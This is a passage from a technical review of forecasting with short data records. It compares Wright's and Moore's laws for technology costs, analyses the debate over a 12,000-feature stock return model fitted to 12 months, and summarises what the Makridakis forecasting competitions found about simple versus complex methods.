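In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws can be the same law in different terms. Suppose that the cost falls exponentially and total production grows exponentially:

y = B exp(−mt) and x = A exp(gt)

Solving the second equation for t gives t = ln(x/A)/g. Substituting this into the first gives

y = B(x/A)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g. As long as production keeps growing at the rate g, both laws make the same forecast, and no amount of data can separate them.

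Nagy and colleagues found that total production grew roughly exponentially in almost every record, and that the fitted Wright exponents were close to m/g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the check on 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), relating yearly changes in log cost to yearly changes in log total production. The next table compares the two exponents for five of them.

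| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost (m) | Yearly growth in log production (g) | Volatility of that growth | m/g | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.122 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.128 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.133 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Polystyrene | 0.061 | 0.214 | 0.149 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.337 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

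The match is close when production grows steadily and looser when growth is volatile compared with its average, as for polystyrene and wind turbines. But total production usually grows steadily even when yearly output does not, because each year adds only a small part to the total. Lafond and colleagues' approximation implies that if output grows by about 10% a year, the growth of total production is only 22% as volatile as the growth of output.

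The laws do differ in what they imply for policy. If a government doubled the growth rate of solar production, Wright's law would predict that costs fall faster, while Moore's law would predict no change in how fast they fall. Nagy and colleagues note that their data include too few technologies with non-exponential production to decide between these predictions. Other evidence is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth in which the experience curve (another name for Wright's law) was vastly superior to a time trend. They also cite work by Magee and others, who found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Even a good fit to Wright's law would not show that production lowers costs, because lower prices also increase demand and hence production.

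### Did the third parameter cause the loss?

Nagy and colleagues believe that the formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse at long horizons because its extra parameter made it prone to overfitting. Comparing the formula with its special cases supports this explanation. It can reproduce both the lagged Wright law and Goddard's law exactly, so it never fits the past worse than either, yet its errors grew significantly faster than theirs. The estimated coefficients must therefore have been unsuitable for forecasting, perhaps because they varied too much from sample to sample or because the relationship changed after the calibration period.

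The number of parameters is only part of the explanation. Sahal's argument implies that each combined formula uses two predictors that are nearly the same. If total production grows exponentially, log x rises linearly with t, and log q and log(x − q) rise at the same rate. The data then determine the combined effect of the two predictors well but give almost no information about how much each contributes.

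A rough calculation shows how this can produce good fits and erratic forecasts. Suppose natural log x has stayed within about 0.02 of a straight line for 15 years, and a forecaster adds it to Moore's law to get Nordhaus's formula. Let the noise in log cost be independent from year to year, with variance s². The squared deviations of log x from its line add up to about 15 × 0.02², or 0.006. If log x is again 0.02 from the line in the forecast year, estimating c adds only 0.02²s²/0.006, or 0.07s², to the expected squared error. But if the annual growth of log x drops by 0.05 and stays at the lower rate for ten years, log x ends up 0.5 below its old line, and estimating c adds 0.5²s²/0.006, or 42s².

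The break-even value of c is its standard error, s/√0.006, which is 1.3 when s is 0.1. Only four of the 51 technologies in Lafond and colleagues' data have a Wright exponent that large. So Nordhaus's formula could be correct, with time and learning both lowering costs, and still forecast worse than Moore's law. A third parameter would have a much smaller standard error if its predictor varied independently of the others, but no formula in these hindcasts has such a parameter.

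In the hindcasts, longer horizons also tend to come with smaller calibration samples. In a 15-year record, a forecast ten years ahead can use at most the first five years, and fitting three parameters to five observations leaves only two degrees of freedom. The error model has a term for the horizon but none for the sample size. The forecasts may therefore get worse at long horizons partly because they were fitted to fewer observations. That would still be overfitting, but it would matter less to someone with 30 years of data.

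Lafond and colleagues later cited Nagy and colleagues for the broader claim that, on short records, fitting more than one parameter often makes forecasts worse. The evidence comes from comparing formulas with one slope to formulas with two, and the second predictor was always a near-duplicate of the first.

### Starting from the last observation

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) criticized all six formulas in the earlier study for fitting a line to the whole calibration sample, because the line need not pass through the latest cost. If the latest cost is well above the line, the formula forecasts a sudden drop the next year. They recast Moore's law as a random walk with drift, which starts from the last observation and adds the average past change for each year ahead. On average this gave more accurate forecasts, especially at short horizons. Nagy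 and colleagues had also considered a random walk, but kept the formulas in their historical form and reported that fitted lines gave more stable errors.

The random walk also makes it possible to calculate how large the errors should be. Let K² be the variance of the yearly changes in log cost and m the number of changes used to estimate the drift. Over h years, the new shocks add up to a variance of hK². The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies it by h, which contributes h²K²/m. The expected squared error is therefore

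K²(h + h²/m)

With m = 5, the expected squared forecast error is 1.2K² after one year and 100K² after twenty. Of that 100K², 20K² comes from future shocks and 80K² from estimating one parameter on only five changes. With m = 16, the twenty-year figure is 45K².

Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the technology's own volatility, which let them pool 53 technologies without a mixed-effects model. They made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each from six years of costs (m = 5). Because the forecasts overlapped, they simulated the entire data set many times from the assumed model, hindcast each simulated version in the same way, and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

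Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. A value of 0.63 matched the errors, but estimates from the individual records averaged only about 0.25. The higher value may partly make up for something else, such as changes in trend, and Farmer and Lafond leave open whether the model is correctly specified.

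They gave every technology the same θ, even though its true value probably varies between technologies. They accepted this bias because they judged that estimating a separate θ from such short records would add enough variance to make the forecasts worse. Using θ to adjust the point forecasts reduced the errors by only a few percent, even one year ahead. θ was useful mainly for stating how uncertain a forecast was.

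Errors also fell as m rose from 4 to 16, roughly as expected for a stable process, so including older data did not make the forecasts worse. But Farmer and Lafond had removed 13 technologies whose costs showed no significant fall over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to leave out. The sample therefore favours any method that extrapolates a decline, and real forecasts would probably have done somewhat worse.

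Lafond and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law, with one slope and no intercept. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the expected squared error is

σ²(h + G²/S)

where G is the total growth of log x over the forecast period and S is the sum of its squared yearly growth rates in the calibration sample. If production always grows at the rate g, then G = gh and S = mg², and the formula reduces to Moore's. The two laws then share not only their forecasts but also their uncertainty. If production is going to grow twice as fast as before, G doubles and the part of the error that comes from estimation quadruples. Wright's law is thus least certain about exactly the kind of policy for which people most want to use it.

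In the hindcasts, the two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. Its forecasts again used the actual production figures.

### The solar forecast for 2020

To illustrate their method, Nagy and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the cost of electricity from residential solar systems between 1977 and 2009. They predicted a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range shows the typical size of the error and is not a 95% interval. If log errors are roughly normal, 40% to 50% of outcomes should fall outside such a range.

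The outcome depends on the country. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Power Generation Costs 2020* gives residential costs for 17 markets, assuming a 5% cost of capital. Costs in ten markets were within the range, including India at 5.5 cents, China at 6.3 and Australia at 6.9. Costs in the other seven were above it, including Germany at 13.5 and the United Kingdom at 23.6. California was at 17.6 cents and the other US states at 15.0.

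A second estimate for the United States is a little lower. The U.S. Department of Energy (2018) put the residential cost at 52 cents in 2010, before subsidies. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Documenting a Decade of Cost Declines for PV Systems* reports that by early 2020 residential systems had come 93% of the way from that cost to a target of 10 cents, which implies about 13 cents. Converting the US figures into 2009 dollars would lower them by up to a sixth. The US cost was therefore about twice the forecast or more, and close to or above the top of the range.

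The forecast was for residential solar systems. Nagy and colleagues put the cost at industrial scale at about two thirds of the residential cost, which implies a forecast of 4 cents for large plants in 2020. IRENA's world average for large plants that year was higher, at 5.7 cents, although this was almost exactly the number predicted for residential systems.

One reason for the miss is that solar panels became cheaper much faster than whole systems. *U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System and Energy Storage Cost Benchmark* (Feldman, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the price of panels fell by 85% between 2010 and 2020, while the cost of an installed residential system fell by 64%.

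The forecast's starting point was a larger problem. The same forecast had costs falling threefold from 2020 to 2030, to 2 cents, so the fitted line must have passed through roughly 18 cents in 2010. The actual US cost that year was 31 cents according to IRENA and 52 according to the Department of Energy. Solar costs had risen shortly before the forecast, and Nagy and colleagues noted that their line began with a sharp drop from the last observation. They reported that industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived.

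A forecast that starts from the actual 2010 cost and applies the same threefold fall gives 10 cents on IRENA's figures, where the outcome was 15, and 17 cents on the Department of Energy's, where the outcome was 13. These forecasts are off by factors of 1.5 and 1.3, compared with 2.5 and 2.2 for the fitted line. Farmer and Lafond's criticism would lead one to expect these smaller errors, but one technology forecast from one date is little evidence for the random walk in general.

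## Can a model with more parameters than observations forecast well?

In the technology hindcasts, the formulas with a third parameter did badly. By contrast, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, forecast monthly US stock returns with up to 12,000 parameters fitted to 12 months of data, and reported better results as they added parameters. In a talk, *The Virtue of Complexity* (2022), they quoted the textbook rule that forecasters should use as few parameters as possible, and rejected the view that very large models must fail out-of-sample. By August 2025, at least six papers had challenged their findings, according to *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025). The main question is whether the model learned anything from its 12 observations.

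### Fitting 12 months with 12,000 parameters

Kelly and colleagues started with last month's market return and 14 standard series, such as the dividend-price ratio, interest rates and inflation. They drew a random weight for each of these 15 predictors, took the weighted sum, doubled it, and calculated its sine and cosine. Repeating this 6,000 times gave 12,000 features. The random weights stay fixed, so the only parameters to estimate are the features' coefficients. A regression on enough of these features can approximate almost any smooth relationship between the predictors and the return.

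A regression with as many features as observations can usually match every observation exactly, as the six-parameter polynomial did with the six yearly costs. This is called interpolation. With more features than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit exactly, so the forecaster needs a rule for choosing one. The minimum-norm rule picks the set whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. Suppose there is one observation, with an outcome of 5 and two features equal to 1 and 2. The coefficients 5 and 0 fit exactly, as do 0 and 2.5, but the minimum-norm fit is 1 and 2, whose squares add up to 5, compared with 25 and 6.25 for the other two pairs.

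Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients and no longer fits the data exactly. It minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty equal to z times the sum of the squared coefficients. In the example, z = 5 halves the coefficients to 0.5 and 1, and the fitted value falls from 5 to 2.5. As z approaches zero, ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm fit, which is therefore also called "ridgeless".

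### Why the error peaks and then falls

Estimation variance grows with each added parameter, as in the classical account of bias and variance, but only up to the point of interpolation. The next table shows the estimation variance, in units of the noise variance s², of a one-month forecast from n = 12 observations when the features are independent, normally distributed and useless.

| Features | Estimation variance |
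|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 12 | infinite |
| 14 | 12 |
| 24 | 1.1 |
| 120 | 0.11 |
| 12,000 | 0.001 |

With 12 features, only one set of coefficients fits all 12 returns exactly, and it may need huge positive and negative values. With 24 features, many sets fit exactly, and the one with the smallest coefficients has much less extreme values. The error therefore falls a second time, which is called double descent. If k is the number of features, the variance is s²k/(n − k − 1) before the peak and s²n/(k − n − 1) after it. Mei and Montanari showed in *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) that the bias also peaks in regressions on random features like Kelly and colleagues'.

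The variance falls because the forecast shrinks towards zero, which also shrinks any real signal in it. If the signal is spread evenly over all k features, the minimum-norm fit misses a share of 1 − n/k of it, which is half with 24 features and 99.9% with 12,000. Given this loss and the remaining variance, the fit beats a forecast of zero only if the signal's variance is greater than the noise's. The features would therefore have to explain more than half the variance of returns, whereas the best models explain 1% to 2% of it at monthly intervals.

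Shrinkage helps most near the peak, where the unpenalized coefficients are wildest. With the right penalty the peak disappears altogether.

### The case for complexity

Kelly and colleagues accept that a small model is best if it has the correct form. But forecasters never know the correct form, so a small model is a crude approximation. Adding features improves the approximation but also increases estimation error. Kelly and colleagues proved that, with the best penalty, the improvement always outweighs the added error. The proof assumes that the numbers of features and observations both grow without limit in a fixed ratio, and that the features left out are almost unrelated to those included.

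They also argue that squared error is the wrong measure for an investor. Their strategy takes a position in the stock market proportional to the forecast. If every forecast is ten times too large, the squared error is very large, but profits and risk both rise tenfold. The Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by its standard deviation, stays the same, so a model can have a poor out-of-sample R² and still make money.

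For each month from the early 1930s to 2020, they fitted the model to the previous 12 months and recorded the strategy's return in the following month. They repeated this with 1,000 sets of random weights and averaged the results. The table compares the largest model with ordinary regressions on the 15 predictors. The information ratio is a Sharpe ratio for the part of the return that a constant holding of the market does not explain.

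| Model | Penalty z | Out-of-sample R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 predictors | Almost 0 | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| 15 predictors | 1,000 | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12,000 features | 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The large model's information ratio has a t-statistic of 2.9. As predicted, the strategy's Sharpe ratio dipped when there were about 12 features and then rose. It cut its holdings before 14 of 15 recessions, which Kelly and colleagues took as a sign of learning.

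But the second row of the table shows that most of the improvement came from shrinkage. With the same penalty, the model with 15 predictors had a slightly lower Sharpe ratio than the model with 12,000 features, but a slightly higher information ratio. The large model does have some advantages. Its worst monthly loss was half the small model's, and the small model's returns did not fully explain its returns (information ratio 0.26, t = 2.5). With 60 months of data, the large model had a slightly lower Sharpe ratio than the small model (0.42 against 0.44) but a much higher information ratio (0.25 against 0.10).

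### Effective degrees of freedom

When a penalty restrains a model's parameters, the effective degrees of freedom measure its flexibility better than the number of parameters does. They are the sum of how much each fitted value in the calibration sample rises when the outcome for that observation is raised by one unit, with each outcome raised in turn. For ordinary least squares, this sum equals the number of parameters. In the example with one observation and two features, the minimum-norm fit has one effective degree of freedom, because the fitted value always equals the outcome. With z = 5, the fitted value moves only half as much as the outcome, so the model has half an effective degree of freedom.

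For ridge regression with an unpenalized intercept, the formula is

effective degrees of freedom = 1 + sum of d/(d + z)

Each d is the variance of the features along one of the independent directions in which they vary. Once their average is subtracted, 12 observations can vary in at most 11 such directions, however many features there are. The total therefore cannot exceed 12, and the minimum-norm fit reaches that limit.

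Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, give the example of a model with 1,000 features and a penalty of a billion. Its only effective degree of freedom is the intercept, while an unpenalized regression on 15 predictors has 16 if there is enough data. The same penalty also reduces a model with 12,000 features to one degree of freedom. If each feature has a variance of 1, the values of d add up to 12,000, so the features' coefficients together add at most 12,000 divided by a billion, or 0.000012, degrees of freedom. The forecast is then the average of the last 12 returns. With z = 1,000, as in Kelly and colleagues' table, the 12,000-feature model would have no more than about seven effective degrees of freedom.

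### A weighted average of the last 12 returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains that when there is almost no penalty, the 12,000-feature model's forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the calibration sample. A return gets more weight if the predictors just before it resembled today's. With many random features, the similarity between two months is about exp(−2D²), where D is the distance between their predictor values. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1.

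With many decades of data, the model would find past months with similar interest rates and valuations and average the returns that followed, which is a sensible way to forecast. But most of the predictors change slowly, so in a 12-month sample the most similar month is usually the latest one. The model therefore gives the most weight to recent returns, which makes it a momentum strategy, one that bets on recent gains continuing. When the predictors are volatile, all 12 months are less similar to the present, so the bets shrink. This also explains why the strategy sold before recessions.

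Nagel built a much simpler strategy with the same two properties. It weights the last 12 returns, with weights falling evenly from 12/78 for the latest to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides the weighted sum by the average variance of the predictors. Its information ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the 12,000-feature model in Nagel's replication. After controlling for this strategy, the large model's excess return fell by about two thirds and was no longer significant (t = 0.9).

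The weights in any least-squares forecast depend only on the predictors, so a fixed pattern of weights does not prove that a model has learned nothing. In one experiment, Nagel therefore added a simulated series to the market's returns so that they tended to reverse instead of continuing. A model that learned from its calibration sample should have stopped betting on momentum, but the 12,000-feature model kept making the same kind of bets and lost money, with an information ratio of −0.19 (t = −1.8).

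This test was hard for any model because the correlations between nearby months in the simulated series were only about −0.15 and −0.19, while a correlation estimated from 12 months has a standard error of about 0.29. Twelve months are too few to distinguish momentum from a reversal of this size, so the large model's success with momentum must have come from something other than those 12 months. The experiment does not show that random features are worse at learning than other methods.

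### No gain over the historical average

Guo and colleagues repeated Kelly and colleagues' forecasts, but added an intercept and measured each feature as a deviation from its 12-month average. Without an intercept, the original model had to predict a return of zero when all features were zero. With a very large penalty, the revised model instead predicts the historical average, here the mean of the last 12 returns.

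The forecast error peaked when the number of features equalled the number of observations and fell as more features were added, but it always stayed above the error of the historical average. This matches the calculation for useless features, where extra features reduce the error by moving the forecast toward the average. A falling error is therefore not evidence that the larger model has found a signal.

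The next table shows the results of investing in proportion to each forecast from 1931 to 2020. The last column gives the t-statistic of each strategy's excess return after allowing for the market and the historical-average strategy.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Correlation with historical average | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.51 | – | – |
| Historical average | 0.43 | 1 | – |
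| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| 12,000 features, z = 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| 12,000 features, penalty chosen from past data | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

In the last row, Guo and colleagues chose each month's penalty by fitting the model to 11 months and testing it on the twelfth. This procedure selected the largest available penalty, a billion, in 48% of months. Choosing a penalty from one test month is very noisy, but the model typically had only about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom.

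The historical average also explains when the large model's strategy worked. A strategy based on the historical average had a higher Sharpe ratio than the market before 1975 (0.52 against 0.46), but a much lower one from 1975 (0.35 against 0.56). The large model followed the same pattern. Kelly and colleagues had noticed that their information ratio was about half as large in the second half of their sample, and Nagel found that nearly all the gains came before the 1970s.

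Guo and colleagues conclude that the standard predictors have no forecasting power. Their t-statistics do not justify so strong a conclusion, since a value of 1.46 is compatible with a modest gain. But the claim that 12,000 features can improve on the average's forecast is the one that needs evidence, and these results do not support it.

### How much could 12 months teach?

Nagel also calculated how well the strategy could do in a favourable case, where the model includes every relevant feature and has the correct form. The calculation assumes independent, equally important features and about the same signal strength as in Kelly and colleagues' own examples. An investor who knew the true coefficients would earn a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, but one who estimated 12,000 of them from 12 months of data would earn 0.005, or 0.017 annualised. Even if returns contained no noise, the annualised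 ratio would be only 0.10, because 12 observations determine the coefficients in only 12 of 12,000 directions. Kelly and colleagues' information ratio was about 0.3.

The calculation would be too pessimistic if the true signal lay mostly in the few directions where the features vary most. But slow-moving predictors make learning harder than the calculation assumes.

Fallahgoul (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, derives a worst-case limit that applies to every estimation method. With 12,000 features and a true R² of 2% to 3%, reliable learning takes more than 25 to 30 years of data. No method can reliably learn every relationship of that strength from less data, though an easier one might need less. Fallahgoul also proves that the similarity formula no longer holds when the features are rescaled within each 12-month window, as Kelly and colleagues did, and typical deviations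 exceed 40%. This matters little for Nagel's argument, because Nagel's simple adjustment to the formula produced forecasts that had a 0.93 correlation with the model's own.

Using 30 years of data would create another problem if the relationship between predictors and returns changed over that period. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) splits the forecast error into three parts: error from using the wrong form of model, from having limited data, and from changes over time. A more complex model reduces the first part but needs a longer period of data to control the second, and a longer period increases the third.

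In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) examines when random features can beat a forecast of zero. If the penalty is below a certain threshold, they cannot, however strong the signal. Above it, whether they can depends on the ratio of signal to noise, and a weaker signal requires a larger penalty. If the relationship changes after the calibration period, the signal has to be stronger still. If the signal is weaker in the forecast period than in the calibration data, the damage grows with the number of features. Even so, portfolios that used the theory to set a minimum penalty earned substantially more than a strategy of betting on short-term reversals.

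Two of the original authors have argued that poor forecasts can hide strong predictability. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, calculate how much error a model would add by fitting noise, as a multiple L of the noise variance. L depends only on the predictors. If returns were pure noise, the out-of-sample R² would be about −L, so a model that does better than this must have captured some signal. The true R² is then at least

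(out-of-sample R² + L)/(1 + L)

Suppose L is 0.5, so that pure noise would give an out-of-sample R² of −50%. If the measured R² is −10%, the true R² is at least (0.5 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.5), or about 27%. For US market returns, Chen and colleagues find that the true R² is at least 20%, even though the models' measured R² was negative.

The bound assumes that the noise has the same variance in every month and is independent of the predictors, but stock returns alternate between calm and turbulent periods. Nagel showed that the model takes its largest positions when the predictors are calm. If returns are also calmer then, fitting noise does less harm than L implies, and the formula will show a signal that does not exist. The 20% is also the share that someone who knew the true relationship could predict, but a model fitted to 12 months may not predict any of it.

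### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or evidence. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity, and discuss how complex models learn from small samples. Yang's (2025) lecture slides, *Virtue of Complexity*, summarize their answers to three critics.

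Daniel Buncic found that simple models earn higher Sharpe ratios if they have an intercept and if one averages the forecasts from different random draws before scoring them. Kelly and colleagues scored each draw separately and then averaged the scores. Kelly and Malamud reply that they left out the intercept on purpose, to keep the model from merely learning the well-known momentum effect. With an intercept, the model's returns closely follow those of a momentum strategy. They add that the simple models look good only on the Sharpe ratio and have much lower information ratios. The original results support this for windows of 60 and 120 months, but not for 12. Guo and colleagues argue that leaving out the intercept did not keep the average return out of the model, because features that do not average zero within the window can take the intercept's place.

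Kelly and Malamud argue correctly that averaging many small models creates a complex one. The average forecast from a thousand models with two random features each depends on 2,000 features. If this average does well, its success is not evidence in favor of simple models. This undermines any comparison that labels the average "simple" because each model in it is small.

It also shows that counting features cannot settle the argument. The effective degrees of freedom of an averaged forecast are the mean of those of the models behind it, so if each small model is fitted by ordinary least squares and has two, the average also has two. The average has 2,000 parameters in total, but by this measure it is about as flexible as a straight line. Averaging reduces the variance from the random choice of features but does not remove the noise in the 12 returns. The dispute over averaging also matters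 less for the largest models, because with 12,000 features different random draws give nearly the same forecast.

The second answer is to Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi, who showed that measurement error in the predictors can make added complexity harmful. Kelly and Malamud call this a special case of their own theory. They say that enough artificial noise will ruin any model, and that the experiments with added noise contradict the results on real data.

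They reply to Nagel that the simple momentum rule is a compact copy of what the complex model does. Nagel designed the rule after seeing the complex model's weights, so its success does not show that an investor in 1930 would have found it. They also find the model's failure on artificial returns unsurprising, because Nagel changed the returns without changing the predictors to match. Nagel answers that last month's return is one of the predictors, and that a model with nothing to learn from should break even rather than lose money.

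### Out-of-sample success without learning

Both sides agree that the strategy would have made money on data it was not fitted to. A hindcast like this tests the whole forecasting procedure, including everything the researcher built into it, so the profit does not by itself show that the model found a real pattern, though it is normally good evidence of one. A procedure that produces a momentum strategy whatever the calibration data contain will pass the test if momentum happens to be profitable, even if it has not used any information from those data.

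One can check for learning by replacing the predictors with fakes. Kelly and Malamud created artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but unrelated to returns, and the model's forecasting power disappeared. This seems to show that the real predictors mattered. Nagel objects that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, so they also removed the mechanism that makes the strategy bet less in turbulent times. Nagel instead kept the size of every monthly shock to the predictors and flipped its sign at random, which destroys most of the information about returns but preserves calm and turbulent periods. The information ratio hardly changed, falling from 0.26 to 0.23. (Volatility itself may help to predict returns, so these predictors were not completely uninformative.)

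Guo and colleagues also gave the model features from randomly chosen periods, while keeping the returns in order. In 100 such trials, the misplaced features usually did better than the correct ones, whose Sharpe ratio ranked at the 33rd percentile. At least 95% of the trials also showed a significant excess return over the market, with t-statistics above 2.8. A significance test against the market can therefore correctly detect a profitable strategy without showing whether the profit comes from the predictors or from averaging recent returns.

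More data should also help a model that learns, provided the relationship is stable. In Kelly and colleagues' market forecasts, the large model's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.47 with 12 months of data to 0.41 with 120. Nagel contrasts this with a study by Antoine Didisheim and colleagues, which used similar methods to choose among many individual stocks and got substantially better results with 360 months than with 12. Nagel regards that improvement as a sign that the model was finding real patterns, and accepts that large, suitably shrunk models can outperform small ones that omit relevant predictors.

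## Do simple models usually win, and what helps flexible ones?

Technology costs and stock returns are only two kinds of data. Literature reviews and forecasting competitions cover many more, and their results are mixed.

### A review of 97 comparisons

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. The simple method was more accurate than the complex one, or about as accurate, in 81 of them. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. None of the 32 papers showed on balance that complexity improved accuracy. One of the studies used 34 earlier shows to predict the television audiences of 12 sporting events. Its regression on a single variable had errors 37% smaller than those of two larger regressions.

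But Green and Armstrong judge a method's simplicity by whether the people who use its forecasts can understand it, not by its number of parameters. They explicitly disregard the number of variables, so an election model that gives equal weight to 27 variables counts as simple, as does an average of several forecasts. They recommend asking forecast users how well they understand a method, but rated the methods in the review themselves.

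Green and Armstrong looked for papers through keywords, reference lists and letters to researchers. They deliberately sought evidence for complexity and asked mailing lists for counterexamples. However, they excluded most of the studies people suggested, typically because those studies equated complexity with the number of variables. Some of the excluded studies may be closer to the choice between a line and a quadratic than the ones they kept. Green and Armstrong describe their assessments as crude and do not claim that the search was comprehensive.

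They also did not test whether the gaps could be due to chance, and they object to significance tests in general as a distraction from costs and benefits. The published totals do not allow a sign test because the 81 results include ties and many comparisons come from the same paper.

The average of 27% also depends on which complex methods people tried. Green and Armstrong calculate that the simplest methods had errors 34% lower than the others in the first forecasting competition organised by Spyros Makridakis, in 1982, 27% lower in the second and less than 1% lower in the third. They suspect that entrants had learned to avoid the complex methods that failed badly.

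### The Makridakis competitions

Entrants in these competitions forecast outcomes they have not seen, and the organisers score everyone the same way. The table shows the winning margins in three of the competitions.

| Competition | Data | Most accurate method | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics | Theta, a simple statistical method | 7% against Box–Jenkins, a more complex method |
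| M4 (2018) | 100,000 series of many kinds | Exponential smoothing joined to a neural network | 9.4% against an average of simple methods |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 series of Walmart sales | Average of machine-learning models | 22.4% against exponential smoothing |

Exponential smoothing forecasts a series from a weighted average of its past values, with more weight on recent ones. Theta amounts to exponential smoothing plus a steady drift. In *The M4 competition*, Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) describe Theta's lead over Box–Jenkins as 1%, but this is a difference in percentage points, between average percentage errors of 13% and 14%, and the relative reduction is 7%. M3 is the closest of the three to the problem of a short record, because its yearly series can have as few as 14 observations (University of Nicosia, *M3 competition*).

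In M4, sixteen entries beat the average of simple methods, by 4.5% on average. But pure machine-learning methods did worse than standard statistical ones, according to INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models*. The winning entry combined the two approaches, as Smyl (2020) describes in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*.

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that M5 was the first competition in which all the top methods were pure machine learning and significantly better than every statistical benchmark. But only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat exponential smoothing. The gains of the best 50 teams averaged 40% for Walmart's total sales and only 3% for individual products. Kolassa (2021) found in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* that the winner had a lower squared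 error than exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the series.

The 22.4% in M5 is hard to interpret for two reasons. The winner was the best of thousands of entries scored on a single 28-day period, so some of the margin is probably luck, although four other teams also gained more than 20%. The leading teams also used prices, promotions and special events, which the benchmark ignored. Adding promotions and events to a version of exponential smoothing reduced its error by 6% without any machine learning. But Kolassa notes that Walmart relies little on promotions, so exponential smoothing would probably do worse at retailers that use them heavily.

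In the M6 competition, teams forecast how the returns of 100 stocks and funds would rank over twelve four-week periods in 2022 and 2023. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would fall in each fifth of the group. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) report in *The M6 forecasting competition* that 23% of the top teams beat the forecasting benchmark. Most teams found little they could predict, even with live data and a free choice of methods.

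M5 suited flexible models unusually well because it offered more than five years of daily data, thousands of related series and useful outside variables. Someone with a single annual series has none of these.

### How the ranking changes with sample size

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, tested the effect of sample size. An earlier study had found that statistical methods beat machine learning on monthly M3 series, which had 118 observations on average. Cerqueira and colleagues compared five statistical and five machine learning methods on 90 series of 1,000 observations each. They fitted every method to 18 observations, then added one observation at a time and refitted. At each step they ranked the ten methods by error.

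For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods ranked better with up to about 144 observations, and the machine-learning methods ranked better with larger samples. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, the machine-learning methods only matched the statistical ones as the sample grew. Across all sample sizes, a rule-based machine-learning method had the best average rank one step ahead, 5.11 against 5.26 for the best statistical method. At 18 steps, the statistical method ranked better, 4.77 against 4.95.

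These gaps are small, and Cerqueira and colleagues do not test them for significance. The set-up also put the machine learning methods at a disadvantage in the smallest samples. They predicted each value from the ten before it, so a record of 18 observations gave them only eight training examples. For longer horizons, they used their own forecasts as inputs, which can compound errors. The sample size at which the ranking changes therefore depends on the methods and the data, so 144 observations is not a general threshold.

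*Predicting Default Probabilities for Stress Tests* (Guth, 2022) started with even less data, only four quarters. It compared 43 models of the default risk of Austrian companies, using eight economic variables and four lags of each, or 40 predictors in all. Each later round added one quarter, until the sample reached 52. In every round, each model forecast the next 12 quarters given the actual values of the predictors.

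Guth dropped 21 of the models, 16 because their forecasts were unstable and five because they could not handle more predictors than observations. Nearly all the remaining 22 became more accurate and more stable once observations outnumbered predictors. The most accurate, a Bayesian sum of small decision trees, had an average absolute error of 0.20 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.29 for the model that central banks commonly use. Seven other models were not significantly less accurate than the tree model, and four of these were linear models with some protection against overfitting.

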